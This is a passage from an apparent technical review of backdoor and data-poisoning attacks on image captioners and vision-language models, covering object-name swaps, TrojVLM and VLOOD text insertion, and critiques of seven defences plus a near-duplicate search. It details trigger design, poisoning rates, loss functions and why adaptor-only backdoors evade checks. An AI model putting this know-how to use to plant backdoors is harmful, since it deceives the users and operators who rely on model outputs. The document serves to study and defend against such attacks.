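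An attacker who only supplies data must supply the originals as well as the marked images. If the 5% poisoning rate counts only marked images, which Fan and colleagues do not specify, poisoning a 6,000-image dataset takes 300 marked images and another 300 originals. The pairs are also easy to recognise once somebody looks for them, because the two images differ in at most 256 of 65,536 pixels and their captions differ in one word. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a defender who found such pairs would suspect poisoning, but argue that they are hard to spot because training software shuffles the data. Shuffling would hide the pairs from a person who inspects a small batch, but not from a program that searches the whole dataset for near-duplicate images. None of the defences that Fan and colleagues tested runs such a search.

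### Results on three datasets

For the main experiments, Fan and colleagues changed "dog" to "cat" in Flickr8k and COCO, and "person" to "toothbrush" in Flickr30k. They attacked four captioners. Two follow the design of Show, Attend and Tell, combining a ResNet image encoder with an LSTM, an older type of decoder. The other two, Unified VLP and ViT-GPT2, use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The table gives BLEU-4 and CIDEr scores, first for a captioner trained on clean data and then for the attacked one.

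| Dataset | Captioner | Poisoning rate | Success | BLEU-4, clean → attacked | CIDEr, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | ResNet50-LSTM | 5% | 84.6% | 0.219 → 0.210 | 0.570 → 0.538 |
| Flickr8k | ResNet101-LSTM | 5% | 85.7% | 0.221 → 0.216 | 0.574 → 0.554 |
| Flickr30k | ResNet50-LSTM | 5% | 81.2% | 0.231 → 0.218 | 0.474 → 0.452 |
| Flickr30k | ResNet101-LSTM | 5% | 84.6% | 0.233 → 0.210 | 0.570 → 0.538 |
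| COCO | ResNet101-LSTM | 2.1% | 87.1% | 0.279 → 0.261 | 0.912 → 0.877 |
| COCO | Unified VLP | 2.1% | 89.5% | 0.366 → 0.332 | 1.073 → 1.054 |
| COCO | ViT-GPT2 | 2.1% | 86.3% | 0.389 → 0.364 | 1.161 → 1.133 |

The attack succeeded at similar rates, from 81.2% to 89.5%, on all the captioners. The transformers were no more resistant than the older designs. The success rate was slightly higher on COCO, although the poisoning rate there was less than half as high. Fan and colleagues don't explain why they poisoned a smaller share of COCO. COCO is much larger, so 2.1% of it is still thousands of images, and it may not contain enough suitable dog photographs to poison a larger share.

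The row for ResNet101 on Flickr30k is probably a mistake. Its success rate, BLEU-4, CIDEr and METEOR after the attack are exactly the same as those for ResNet50 on Flickr8k, though the datasets, captioners and swapped objects are all different. Its CIDEr score of 0.538 is also higher than in all the other undefended Flickr30k experiments, where it ranges from 0.436 to 0.469. Most likely, somebody copied the wrong row into the preprint. Leaving the row out doesn't change the overall range of success rates, but then only one of the main results has a person replaced with a toothbrush in the caption.

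The losses in caption quality are small in absolute terms, but some are not negligible. On Flickr8k with ResNet101, BLEU-4 fell by about 2%. Unified VLP lost 9%, and the other two captioners on COCO lost more than 6%, even though they had the lowest poisoning rate. Some of this may be chance. When Fan and colleagues varied the size and strength of the mark on Flickr8k, BLEU-4 moved between 0.187 and 0.213 without any clear pattern, so chance could easily explain a change of 0.005, but a drop of 0.034 is harder to explain that way.

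The success rates may also be based on few photographs. Fan and colleagues don't give the number of test images, but all 16 success rates in the Flickr8k experiments on size and strength match a whole number of successes out of 63, if one rate was rounded down. On Flickr30k, 13 of the 16 match a whole number out of 122. If the Flickr8k test set contained 63 images, a success rate of 85.7% means 54 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 75% to 92%. Some of the other Flickr8k rates don't fit 63, so the test set evidently varied in size between experiments.

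### Moving and resizing the mark

Fan and colleagues moved the mark from the centre of the object's box to its corners, using Flickr8k and ResNet101. The success rate fell from 85.7% at the centre to 51.2% in the bottom right corner and 45.8% in the top left. They explain that the corners often contain background, because an animal rarely fills its whole box. A mark there can change the features of the grass next to a dog instead of the dog itself.

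Even in the corners, the mark was far more successful than any of the older triggers had been at the centre, so placement can't be the main reason those triggers failed. The difference must come from the optimised pattern, the clean originals or the choice of objects. The older triggers had to change people to dogs in the caption, while this one only had to change dogs to cats.

Fan and colleagues compared square marks 8 and 32 pixels wide at four poisoning rates and found that the mark's size mattered more than the poisoning rate.

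| Dataset | Width of mark | 3% poisoned | 5% | 8% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 8 pixels | 57.1% | 66.7% | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| Flickr8k | 32 pixels | 85.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 95.2% |
| Flickr30k | 8 pixels | 41.8% | 62.3% | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| Flickr30k | 32 pixels | 90.2% | 88.5% | 94.3% | 95.1% |

On both datasets, the large mark at a 3% poisoning rate succeeded more often than the small one at 10%. The large mark covers 1.6% of the image and the small one 0.1%. Fan and colleagues suggest that a small mark leaves too much of the dog unchanged, and warn that a large one may extend onto other objects and distort the rest of the caption. The standard mark, 16 pixels wide, is between the two in size.

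The mark's strength mattered less than its size. At a 5% poisoning rate on Flickr8k, attacks succeeded 82.5% of the time when the mark changed pixel values by at most 10 or at most 30, compared with 85.7% for the standard limit of 20. If there were 63 test images, that is a difference of two images. Fan and colleagues conclude that a limit of 10 weakens the attack somewhat, but on this evidence a mark half as strong as the standard one might work equally well. Shape also hardly mattered. The success rates for triangles and circles were within a percentage point of the rate for the square.

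### What counts as a success

Fan and colleagues aimed for a caption that is accurate except for one name, but the success rate only measures whether the target word appears. If that word is "cat", then "a cat sits on a chair" counts as a success for a marked photograph of a dog swimming, and so does "a dog and a cat in the water". The BLEU-4, CIDEr and METEOR scores don't measure the accuracy of the rest of these captions either, because they come from images without the mark. Guo and colleagues measure the success of their attack the same way. This measure could not work for *TokenSwap* (2025), an attack that exchanges the subject and object of a sentence, because the false caption contains the same words as the true one.

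Yuan and colleagues did check the rest of the caption, by calculating the similarity between the model's captions for the same image with and without the trigger. The score was 0.76 for the swap from dog to cat. A model trained without the backdoor part of the loss scored 0.92 and made the swap in only 2% of tests. Part of that gap comes from the swapped word itself, which may occur several times in a long description, so the score is only a rough measure of how much else changed. On images without the trigger, "cat" replaced "dog" at a rate of 1% both before and after the attack. Fan and colleagues do not report a false trigger rate, although their account of the older triggers predicts that a word poorly tied to its trigger would also appear in captions for unmarked images.

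They also did not show the marked images to a captioner trained on clean data. This omission is serious because the mark is an adversarial pattern that makes an object detector report a cat, and it might make an unpoisoned captioner do the same. The experiments with different poisoning rates partly address this problem. The pattern's adversarial effect alone would not depend on the poisoning rate, but success with the small mark on Flickr30k rose from 41.8% to 75.4% as that rate went from 3% to 10%. At least a third of the marked images therefore got false captions because of the additional poison. For the large mark, the success rate hardly changed, which could mean that a little poison was enough or that the pattern would have worked without any.

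Another open question is whether the captioner ties the mark to the object underneath it. Every test image contains exactly one source object, so a captioner could pass by learning to write "cat" instead of "dog" whenever a mark appears anywhere in the image. The lower success rates in the corners of the box suggest that position matters somewhat. A photograph of two dogs with a mark on one of them would be a better test, because a captioner that ties the mark to the object should mention a dog and a cat. Marking the chair instead of the dog would be another. Yuan and colleagues' logo worked from the corner of the whole image, which shows that an attacker can swap a name without tying the swap to a place in the image. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, made models call cats "dogs" with no added mark.

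Fan and colleagues offer attention maps as evidence that the captioner does make the connection. These maps show how much weight each part of the image receives as the captioner produces each word. In their examples, the weight is on the dog both when the captioner writes "dog" for the clean image and when it writes "cat" for the marked one. For words that name other things, the weight is on other parts of the image. A successful attack should produce this pattern, but the mark is in the middle of the dog, so the maps can't show whether the captioner is responding to the mark, the dog or both. The maps also cover only a handful of photographs.

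In one of these examples, more than the object's name changed. The captioner described the clean image as "A brown dog is playing with a sprinkle" and the marked one as "A brown cat is jumping up to catch a sprinkle". Fan and colleagues reasonably consider both descriptions accurate apart from the animal, but a mark meant to affect one noun also changed the verb. A success rate based on the word "cat" would not measure whether the new verb was right.

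Some of the successes on Flickr8k and COCO may be ordinary confusions of dogs with cats. A captioner would hardly ever mistake a person for a toothbrush, so the 81.2% on Flickr30k is stronger evidence that the attack caused the false captions. But a caption like "a toothbrush sits on the chair" is at least as conspicuous as "you are under attack", and anyone who read it beside the photograph would know that something was wrong.

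## How defences built for classifiers fared on captions

Fan and colleagues tested their attack against seven existing methods for finding or removing backdoors. Most had been developed for classifiers, which are networks that give each input one label from a fixed list. The results were mixed, although Fan and colleagues reported that all seven methods failed. Two methods cut the attack's success rate by about a fifth to a third, another worked when the false word was absurd, and some of the tests could not have shown much about whether the defence worked.

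Most of the failures have a common cause. A backdoor in a classifier usually has one target class, and any image with the trigger gets that label. The poisoned training examples therefore all have the same wrong label, so a defender can check each label for a minority of examples that differ from the rest. Once the classifier is in use, the trigger determines the entire output, whatever else is in the image. Both signs of a backdoor are much weaker after the object-name attack, in which a faint mark on a dog makes the captioner write "cat". The training pairs have no class labels to group them by, the poisoned captions may have little in common except the word "cat", and the trigger controls perhaps one word in ten.

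### STRIP: blending images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each image as it arrives. It blends the image with other images, one at a time, and gives every blend to the classifier. If a handwritten 8 has no trigger, the classifier assigns various labels to its blends with a 5, a 3 or a 0. If the 8 carries a trigger for the label 7, and the trigger survives the blending, the classifier labels every blend 7.

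Entropy measures this consistency. It is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on one label, and it rises as the probability spreads over more labels. For $N$ blends and $M$ labels, where $y_{ni}$ is the probability of label $i$ for blend $n$, the score of the incoming image is

$$H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{ni}\log_2 y_{ni}\Big)$$

The defender calculates this score for images known to be clean and sets a threshold that rejects, for example, 1% of them. Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each experiment, with 100 blends of each image. At the 1% threshold, STRIP missed 1.85% of the triggered images in one experiment and none in the other four. STRIP also worked when the trigger was 90% transparent.

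Fan and colleagues tested STRIP by blending a clean image and a poisoned image with 500 others each, and found that the two sets of entropies had very similar distributions. They attribute this to the trigger affecting only the name of one object. As a rough estimate, if the ten words of a caption have an average entropy of 2 bits and the trigger makes one of them certain, the average falls by 10%, to 1.8 bits. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so a 10% fall would be about a third of a standard deviation. If the entropies were normally distributed and the threshold rejected 1% of clean images, STRIP would then catch only about 2% of triggered ones.

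The explanation is therefore plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Fan and colleagues appear to have used one clean and one poisoned image from each dataset. The 500 blends give a precise score for each image, but they don't show how much scores vary between images, which determines how many triggered images a threshold would catch. Fan and colleagues also don't explain how they calculated entropy for a whole caption.

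They also didn't try STRIP on a captioner that produces a fixed sentence. With such a captioner, all blends of a triggered image should get the same caption, so the entropy should be very low. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether their version of STRIP can detect any backdoor in a captioner. Their other tests don't include an easier attack for comparison either.

STRIP can also miss backdoors in classifiers. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that worked 98.2% of the time on seven kinds of object but rarely on ships or trucks. They concluded that STRIP could detect this kind of backdoor only if the defender already had some triggered images, and they excluded such backdoors from their threat model. The object-name attack is similar, since the attacker puts the mark only on dogs. *MISA* (2021) describes backdoored classifiers of traffic signs and clothing for which the two entropy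 distributions overlap so much that no threshold could separate them. In some of its examples, blending destroyed the trigger's effect.

### Grad-CAM: heat maps

Grad-CAM is a general tool for seeing which parts of an image influenced a network's output. It calculates how strongly the score of a word or label depends on each feature map from the image encoder, then adds up the maps, weighted by that strength, to produce a heat map of the image. If a trigger in the corner of a photograph of a dog made the model write "cat", the heat map for that word should be bright in the corner and fairly dark over the dog.

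Fan and colleagues report that the area under their mark became brighter in the heat map. But the mark is in the middle of the dog, which is also bright in the heat map of a clean photograph, so the two areas merge. They conclude that an observer would have difficulty seeing anything wrong. They support this with a few example images and did not ask any observers to tell clean heat maps from poisoned ones.

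This is the only one of the seven failures clearly caused by the mark's position. Moving the mark to a corner of the dog's bounding box might make it easier to see in a heat map, but the attack would also succeed much less often, as the earlier experiments on placement showed. Even a perfect heat map would show the defender only that something on the animal made the captioner write "cat". Somebody would still have to look at the photograph and notice that the animal is a dog.

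### Spectral Signatures: outliers in the training data

A victim who trains the captioner can look for the poison before using the model. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, first train a classifier on the suspect data, then collect the vectors that one of its later layers produces for all the examples with a given label. They find the direction $v$ in which these vectors vary most, and give example $i$ the score

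$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $R(x_i)$ is the example's vector and $\hat R$ is the average for the label. If the poisoned examples form a group far from the others, $v$ will point roughly towards that group, and its members will have the highest scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number that might be poisoned, and trains the classifier again.

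Tran and colleagues prove that this works if the two groups are far enough apart. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the group and no direction has a variance above $\sigma^2$ within either the clean or the poisoned examples, it is sufficient that

$$\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

With 5% poison, the averages must be about 11 standard deviations apart for the guarantee to hold. In practice, a smaller gap may be enough. In one experiment, the method removed all 250 poisoned images from the roughly 5,000 with the target label, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 1.0%.

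Fan and colleagues had no labels, so they put 1,000 clean and 200 poisoned samples into a single group. They took the features from the last layer of the image encoder, reduced them to 128 dimensions and calculated the scores. The scores of the clean and poisoned samples overlapped, with no obvious dividing line.

The single group may be the main reason. Randomly chosen photographs vary in many ways unrelated to the poison, such as whether they show people or landscapes, so $\sigma$ is large and the direction of greatest variation probably reflects the subject of each photograph. Tran and colleagues found that their method still worked after they merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", but an entire captioning dataset is much more varied. A defender could use smaller groups by running the calculation on all the pairs whose captions contain "cat", then doing the same for every other common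 noun. Fan and colleagues don't report trying this. The approach could still run into difficulty if the dataset had few real cats, because most of the pairs in the "cat" group might then be poisoned.

The choice of layer could also matter. Tran and colleagues could not detect the poison in raw pixels. They explain that a trained network amplifies the trigger because the trigger helps predict the label. An image encoder amplifies it only if the victim trains the encoder on the poisoned data, and Fan and colleagues don't say whether their victim did.

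Spectral Signatures can fail even with labels. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test on a classifier in which the defender already knew the target class. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the method was supposed to flag 135. It flagged no poisoned images for most pairs of source and target classes, and about half of them for the best pair. The failure on captions may therefore have a cause other than the lack of classes. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still describes the calculation as something a defender does class by class.

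### Activation clustering: a test with the proportions reversed

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also take the examples one label at a time. They reason that a classifier labels a real speed-limit sign by its features, but labels a poisoned stop sign as a speed limit because it recognises a stop sign with a trigger. The two signs should therefore produce different activations in the last hidden layer. The method reduces these activations to ten dimensions and divides them into two clusters. On handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the clusters matched the clean and poisoned examples almost perfectly.

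The algorithm always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them is poison. One option is to suspect a cluster that is much smaller than the other. Another is the silhouette score, which compares an example's average distance $a$ from its own cluster with its average distance $b$ from the other one:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Chen and colleagues average the score over all examples with a given label. In their experiments, clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.13, so they suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

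Fan and colleagues write that they used 1,000 poisoned and 200 clean samples. This reverses the proportions the method requires, because a defender who suspected the smaller cluster would throw out the clean data. They may have swapped the numbers by mistake, since the test of Spectral Signatures used 1,000 clean and 200 poisoned samples. At a 5% poisoning rate, Flickr8k would have only about 300 poisoned training images, so they could have had 1,000 poisoned samples only if they counted captions separately or poisoned more of the data.

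They report silhouette scores of 0.6062 for the poisoned samples and 0.6786 for the clean ones on Flickr8k, and 0.8985 and 0.9013 on Flickr30k. They argue that the method fails because poisoned samples should score at least 0.1 higher than clean ones, whereas theirs scored slightly lower. However, Chen and colleagues calculate one score for the whole class and compare it with that of an unpoisoned class, rather than comparing the two clusters with each other. By that method, scores of 0.6 to 0.9 are several times the recommended threshold and would lead the defender to suspect poisoning.

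A silhouette score of 0.6 wouldn't mean the method had worked, because the threshold comes from small classifiers and a clean set of captioned photographs might score the same. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) shows this problem in classifiers, where many sets of clean images had higher scores than sets with triggered images mixed in. To show whether the method worked, Fan and colleagues would have had to report the score for clean data alone and the number of poisoned samples in each cluster. Their plot of the activations shows no clear separation between clean and poisoned samples, which is better evidence of failure than the scores.

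They also left out the check that Chen and colleagues recommend most strongly. The defender removes a suspicious cluster, trains a new classifier without it, and uses that classifier to label the removed examples. Clean examples mostly get their original label, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of their source class. The check could also work for captions, even though they have no classes. If a removed pair has the caption "a cat runs across the grass" and the new captioner describes the image as a dog, the pair is suspect. The mark might complicate this, because the attacker optimised it to resemble a cat to a neural network, so it could also fool the new captioner.

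### Beatrix and inserted text

*Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested two filters, Spectral Signatures and Beatrix, on a different attack, VLOOD. This attack makes a vision-language model insert a fixed phrase into otherwise accurate captions. Beatrix records how strongly features occur together in the clean examples of each class, and flags examples whose combinations deviate too far from that pattern.

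Beatrix found 3.57% of the poisoned samples, or about 107 if it searched all 3,000 that the attack uses. The attack success rate was 99.9% without a defence, and it stayed the same after filtering with either Beatrix or Spectral Signatures. Lyu and colleagues attribute Beatrix's failure to the lack of a target class, since Beatrix examines one class at a time. They argue that Spectral Signatures failed because it analyses the features of the image encoder, whereas the backdoor affects the text. This is especially plausible for their models, because the attacker trains the adaptor and leaves the encoder frozen, so the poisoned data cannot teach the encoder to amplify the trigger.

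The detection rate of 3.57% is a better measure of the defence's failure than the unchanged success rate, which exaggerates it slightly. A filter could remove much of this poison without weakening the attack. In a separate experiment, Lyu and colleagues reduced the number of training samples from 3,000 to 1,000, and the success rate was still 99.9%.

Neither filter fits the threat model, however. The VLOOD attacker trains the model and hands it over, so the victim never receives the poisoned pairs to filter. A victim who did receive them would not need Beatrix, because the same phrase appears in every poisoned caption and counting repeated phrases would find it. The test shows that the two methods don't transfer to this kind of model, but it doesn't show that the poisoned data is hard to recognise.

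### ONION: improbable words

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, designed their defence for text classifiers whose triggers are words. Many such attacks insert a meaningless word like "cf" into a sentence. ONION removes each word in turn and uses a language model to measure whether the sentence becomes more natural. The measure is perplexity, which is high when the language model gives the text a low probability. If $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and $p_i$ its perplexity without word $i$, the suspicion score of that word is

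$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

On three datasets, removing high-scoring words lowered the attacks' success rate by up to 56 percentage points on average and reduced the classifiers' accuracy by about one point.

In the object-name attack the trigger is in the image, so there is no trigger word to find, but a defender can still use ONION to look for the false word in the training captions. Fan and colleagues compared 100 clean and 100 poisoned captions from each of two datasets. On Flickr8k, where "cat" replaced "dog", the clean and poisoned captions had similar scores. On Flickr30k, where "toothbrush" replaced "person", many more of the false words had high scores. Because a toothbrush can't run, a language model gives "a toothbrush is running" a low probability even without access to the picture.

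The attack is therefore harder to detect the more plausible its substitution is. Replacing "dog" with "cat" escapes detection, and replacing "stop sign" with "right-turn sign" would too. An attacker who wanted a more striking falsehood would often have to use improbable captions. Fan and colleagues don't report how many toothbrush captions a particular threshold would catch, or how many clean ones it would wrongly flag, so the size of this disadvantage is unknown.

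ONION's formula is also better suited to inserted words than to replaced ones. Removing "cf" repairs a sentence, but removing "cat" from "a cat runs across the grass" leaves the ungrammatical "a runs across the grass". The false noun may therefore get a low suspicion score, just as the true one would. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) describes a similar limit in text classifiers, where ONION performs poorly when the trigger is a sentence structure instead of an added word. Comparing the noun with likely alternatives, instead of removing it, might catch more nouns that don't fit the sentence, such as "toothbrush". No method that uses only the caption can reliably catch "cat", because the sentence is normal and only the photograph contradicts it.

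### I-BAU and CLP: repairing the captioner

The last two methods change the trained model and do not require the defender to find any poisoned examples or know the target class.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, proposed I-BAU, which needs a small set of clean examples. It looks for a single pattern $\delta$ that causes as many errors as possible when added to all of them, and adjusts the model so that the pattern no longer has this effect:

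$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

The limit $C$ keeps the pattern small. Zeng and colleagues found that just alternating between the two steps gave erratic results, so their method also accounts for how the worst pattern changes as the model changes. On classifiers, the method could work with as few as 100 clean examples.

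CLP, by Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, needs no examples at all. A small trigger can change a classifier's output only if some of the network's channels, the separate filters in each layer, react strongly to small changes in the image. The most a channel's output can change for a given change in the image is its Lipschitz constant, and the channel's weights give an upper bound on it. CLP compares the channels within each layer and removes channel $k$ if

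$$\sigma(W_k)>\mu+u\,s$$

where $\sigma(W_k)$ measures how much the channel's weights can amplify an input, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of this measure in the layer, and $u$ is a number that the defender chooses.

Fan and colleagues applied each method to two captioners with a ResNet101 encoder.

| Dataset | Defence | Success | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | None | 85.7% | 0.216 | 0.554 |
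| Flickr8k | I-BAU | 59.3% | 0.206 | 0.513 |
| Flickr8k | CLP | 65.7% | 0.211 | 0.507 |
| Flickr30k | None | 84.6% (doubtful) | – | – |
| Flickr30k | I-BAU | 56.4% | 0.224 | 0.421 |
| Flickr30k | CLP | 68.9% | 0.219 | 0.434 |

The undefended result for Flickr30k comes from the row that was probably copied by mistake, but other Flickr30k experiments with the same mark size and poisoning rate had attack success rates of 81% to 88%, so about 85% is a reasonable baseline. On Flickr8k, I-BAU lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points and CLP by 20, and both lowered CIDEr by 7% to 8%.

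Fan and colleagues call both methods ineffective because the success rates did not fall very low. That is a fair practical judgement, since nobody would want to use a captioner that still misnames more than half of the marked dogs. The reductions are probably real, though, because chance would rarely produce a fall of 20 points even if each rate comes from only about 63 photographs, as some of the Flickr8k results suggest. But with so few photographs, the difference between I-BAU and CLP on Flickr8k could easily be due to chance.

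A stronger repair might have done more to remove the backdoor. Fan and colleagues don't report how many clean images they gave I-BAU, what limit they set on the pattern or how many channels they removed with CLP. Each setting balances removing the backdoor against preserving the captions, and they give only one result per method and dataset. To show that the methods can't remove the backdoor, they would have needed to vary the settings until caption quality collapsed.

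Still, there are reasons to expect both methods to work less well on this attack. I-BAU may train the captioner to resist the wrong pattern, because the pattern that damages a whole caption most need not be one that changes a single noun. I-BAU also adds the same pattern to every image in the same position, while the attacker's mark moves with the object. CLP removes unusually sensitive channels, but Fan and colleagues optimised their mark to imitate features of the target object that a network already recognises. The backdoor may therefore use the channels that normally respond to cats, which need not be unusually sensitive. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) criticises CLP more generally for ignoring data, which can reveal how a backdoored network behaves. None of these explanations has direct experimental support in captioners.

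### Searching for near-identical images

A simpler defence is to search the training data for the near-identical pairs that the object-name attack adds. Fan and colleagues concede that this would defeat the attack if the search were fast enough.

Suppose the training set contains a photograph with the caption "a dog runs across the wet grass" and a marked copy with the caption "a cat runs across the wet grass". A program can divide each image, 256 pixels wide and high, into 64 squares of 1,024 pixels and record the average brightness of each square. The mark changes 256 pixels by at most 20 levels each, so the changes in the 64 averages add up to at most $256\times20/1024=5$ levels. If two unrelated photographs differ by 30 levels per square on average, their total difference is 1,920 levels. The program can therefore easily match the copy to the original, even with some allowance for image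 compression. It can then compare the two captions, which differ only in "dog" and "cat".

Real datasets also contain innocent near-duplicates, such as photographs taken a second apart or uploaded twice. People who describe two such photographs independently rarely write the same sentence with one noun changed, and they are even less likely to do so in all five captions. The defender could delete both copies, or look at the photograph and keep the copy with the true caption.

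Comparing every image with every other takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. The table is based on a processor that compares ten billion numbers per second, with 64 numbers per image.

| Collection | Images | Comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 8,092 | 33 million | 0.2 seconds |
| Flickr30k | 31,783 | 505 million | 3 seconds |
| COCO | 330,000 | 54 billion | 6 minutes |
| Large web collection | 1 billion | 500 million billion | about 100 years |

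This simple search is practical for every dataset that Fan and colleagues used. For a billion images, the defender can start with the captions. The program blanks out each word in turn and stores the results, such as "a ___ runs across the wet grass", in an index. Two captions that differ in one word will share an entry, so the program only has to compare images whose captions share an entry. A billion ten-word captions would produce ten billion entries, which at 16 bytes each would take up 160 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary disk. Common captions would produce many innocent matches, but the image comparison would eliminate most of them.

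The search is useless to someone who has downloaded a trained captioner without its training data. Fan and colleagues also expect attackers to adapt by making the poisoned pairs less similar to their originals, but they did not test whether the attack would still work. The attack might weaken, because the originals help it only when the mark is almost the only difference between the two images.

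## Inserted text in captioners built on large language models, 2024–2025

Many people who use a captioner download a finished model, so they never see its training data. Two attacks developed by Weimin Lyu of Stony Brook University and colleagues target these users. The team presented TrojVLM at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024 and VLOOD at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. Both attacks insert a fixed text into the caption when an image contains the trigger, and are meant to leave the rest of the caption accurate. For example, "a brown dog runs across the grass" might become "a brown dog bad model with backdoor injection runs across the grass".

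### Why the adaptor is enough

Older captioners learned to write from captions alone, so an attacker had to train the decoder to produce the target text. A captioner like BLIP-2 contains a language model that can already write almost any sentence given the right prompt, and the adaptor supplies part of that prompt. Li and colleagues, who designed BLIP-2, call the adaptor's 32 output vectors "soft visual prompts". These vectors don't have to correspond to actual words.

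The language model gets all its information about the image from these vectors. The attacker therefore only has to teach the adaptor to respond to signs of the trigger in the encoder's output by producing vectors that make the language model write the target text. The language model's own parameters don't change.

Training more of the model gives the attacker no clear advantage. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports TrojVLM attacks on LLaVA that trained only the adaptor, the adaptor and the encoder, or all seven billion parameters, and the success rate was 100% in each case. This qualifies an earlier result from Yuan and colleagues, whose attack on object names fell from a 98% success rate to 26% when they froze the encoder. A frozen encoder evidently passes on enough information about a small patch to trigger a fixed phrase, though it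 may not pass on enough to replace one animal with another in the caption.

An attacker also has a reason to leave the encoder and language model unchanged. The original weights of both are public, so a victim could detect any change by comparing the files. This check doesn't work for the adaptor, because developers normally retrain it for each new task and a victim expects it to differ. Developers still build models this way. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes training only a small adaptor between a frozen encoder and the frozen language model GLM-5.2. Attackers still use this design too. *FreqDoor* (2026) plants its backdoor in the adaptor alone.

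The backdoor stays with that one adaptor, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) describes an attack on the encoder instead, so any other vision-language model built on that encoder inherits the backdoor. A backdoor in the adaptor seems to occupy only a small subspace of the adaptor's weights (*ProjLens*, 2026), and some later defences use this property.

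### TrojVLM: a patch and a sentence

The trigger in TrojVLM is a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, which covers just under 0.8% of the image. Lyu and colleagues tried three target texts: the word "banana", the sentence "i have successfully attacked this model, lol" and the web address "www.attacksuccessfully.com". By default, they poisoned 10% of the data, inserting the text at a random position in every caption of each poisoned image. The captioner can't learn a fixed position for the text, but every training caption for a triggered image contains it. Training therefore favours adding the text over stopping if the description is complete and the text hasn't appeared.

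The training objective has two parts. The first is the ordinary language-modelling loss, averaged separately over clean and poisoned pairs. If $o_1,\dots,o_N$ are the words of the training caption and $I$ is the image, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}=-\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{clean}}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i}\log p(o_i\mid o_{<i},I)\Big]-\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{poisoned}}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i}\log p(o_i\mid o_{<i},I)\Big]$$

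where $o_{<i}$ stands for the words before word $i$. Lyu and colleagues found that a captioner trained with this loss alone sometimes repeated the target text or wrote nonsense such as "eating a spoon". They added a semantic-preservation loss, which compares vectors instead of probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}}=-\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{clean}}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i}\cos(\hat e_i,e_i)\Big]-\operatorname*{avg}_{\text{poisoned}}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i}\cos(\hat e_i,e_i)\Big]$$

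Here $e_i$ is the language model's vector for the correct word, $\hat e_i$ is the vector the captioner predicts, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}}$.

The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the correct word. If that word is "dog", it makes no difference whether the rest of the probability goes to "puppy" or to "spoon". The second loss gives partial credit for words close in meaning to the correct one, because such words tend to have similar vectors. On poisoned pairs the correct words include the target text, so despite its name, this loss rewards the attack as well as preserving the description.

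The table shows the results for BLIP-2. The CIDEr scores are for attacks that used the sentence as the target text, and they are on a scale 100 times larger than the one Fan and colleagues used.

| Dataset | CIDEr, clean captioner | CIDEr, attacked, ordinary images | CIDEr, attacked, triggered images (target text deleted) | Success: word | Success: sentence | Success: web address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
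| Flickr8k | 113.5 | 114.7 | 114.3 | 97.6% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Flickr30k | 95.1 | 96.6 | 99.4 | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| COCO | 134.7 | 135.8 | 136.8 | 98.5% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

The attack succeeded 97.6% to 99.7% of the time, and 95.6% to 98.6% of the time on two other vision-language models, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. Lyu and colleagues don't report a false trigger rate for captions, but in their question-answering tests, the target text never appeared without the trigger.

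The attacked captioner scored higher than the clean one on all three datasets, but it also had more training. Lyu and colleagues first trained a clean captioner and then continued training it with the poisoned data to produce the attacked version. The benefit of the extra training could hide harm done by the backdoor. A fair comparison would have continued training the clean captioner for as long on clean data.

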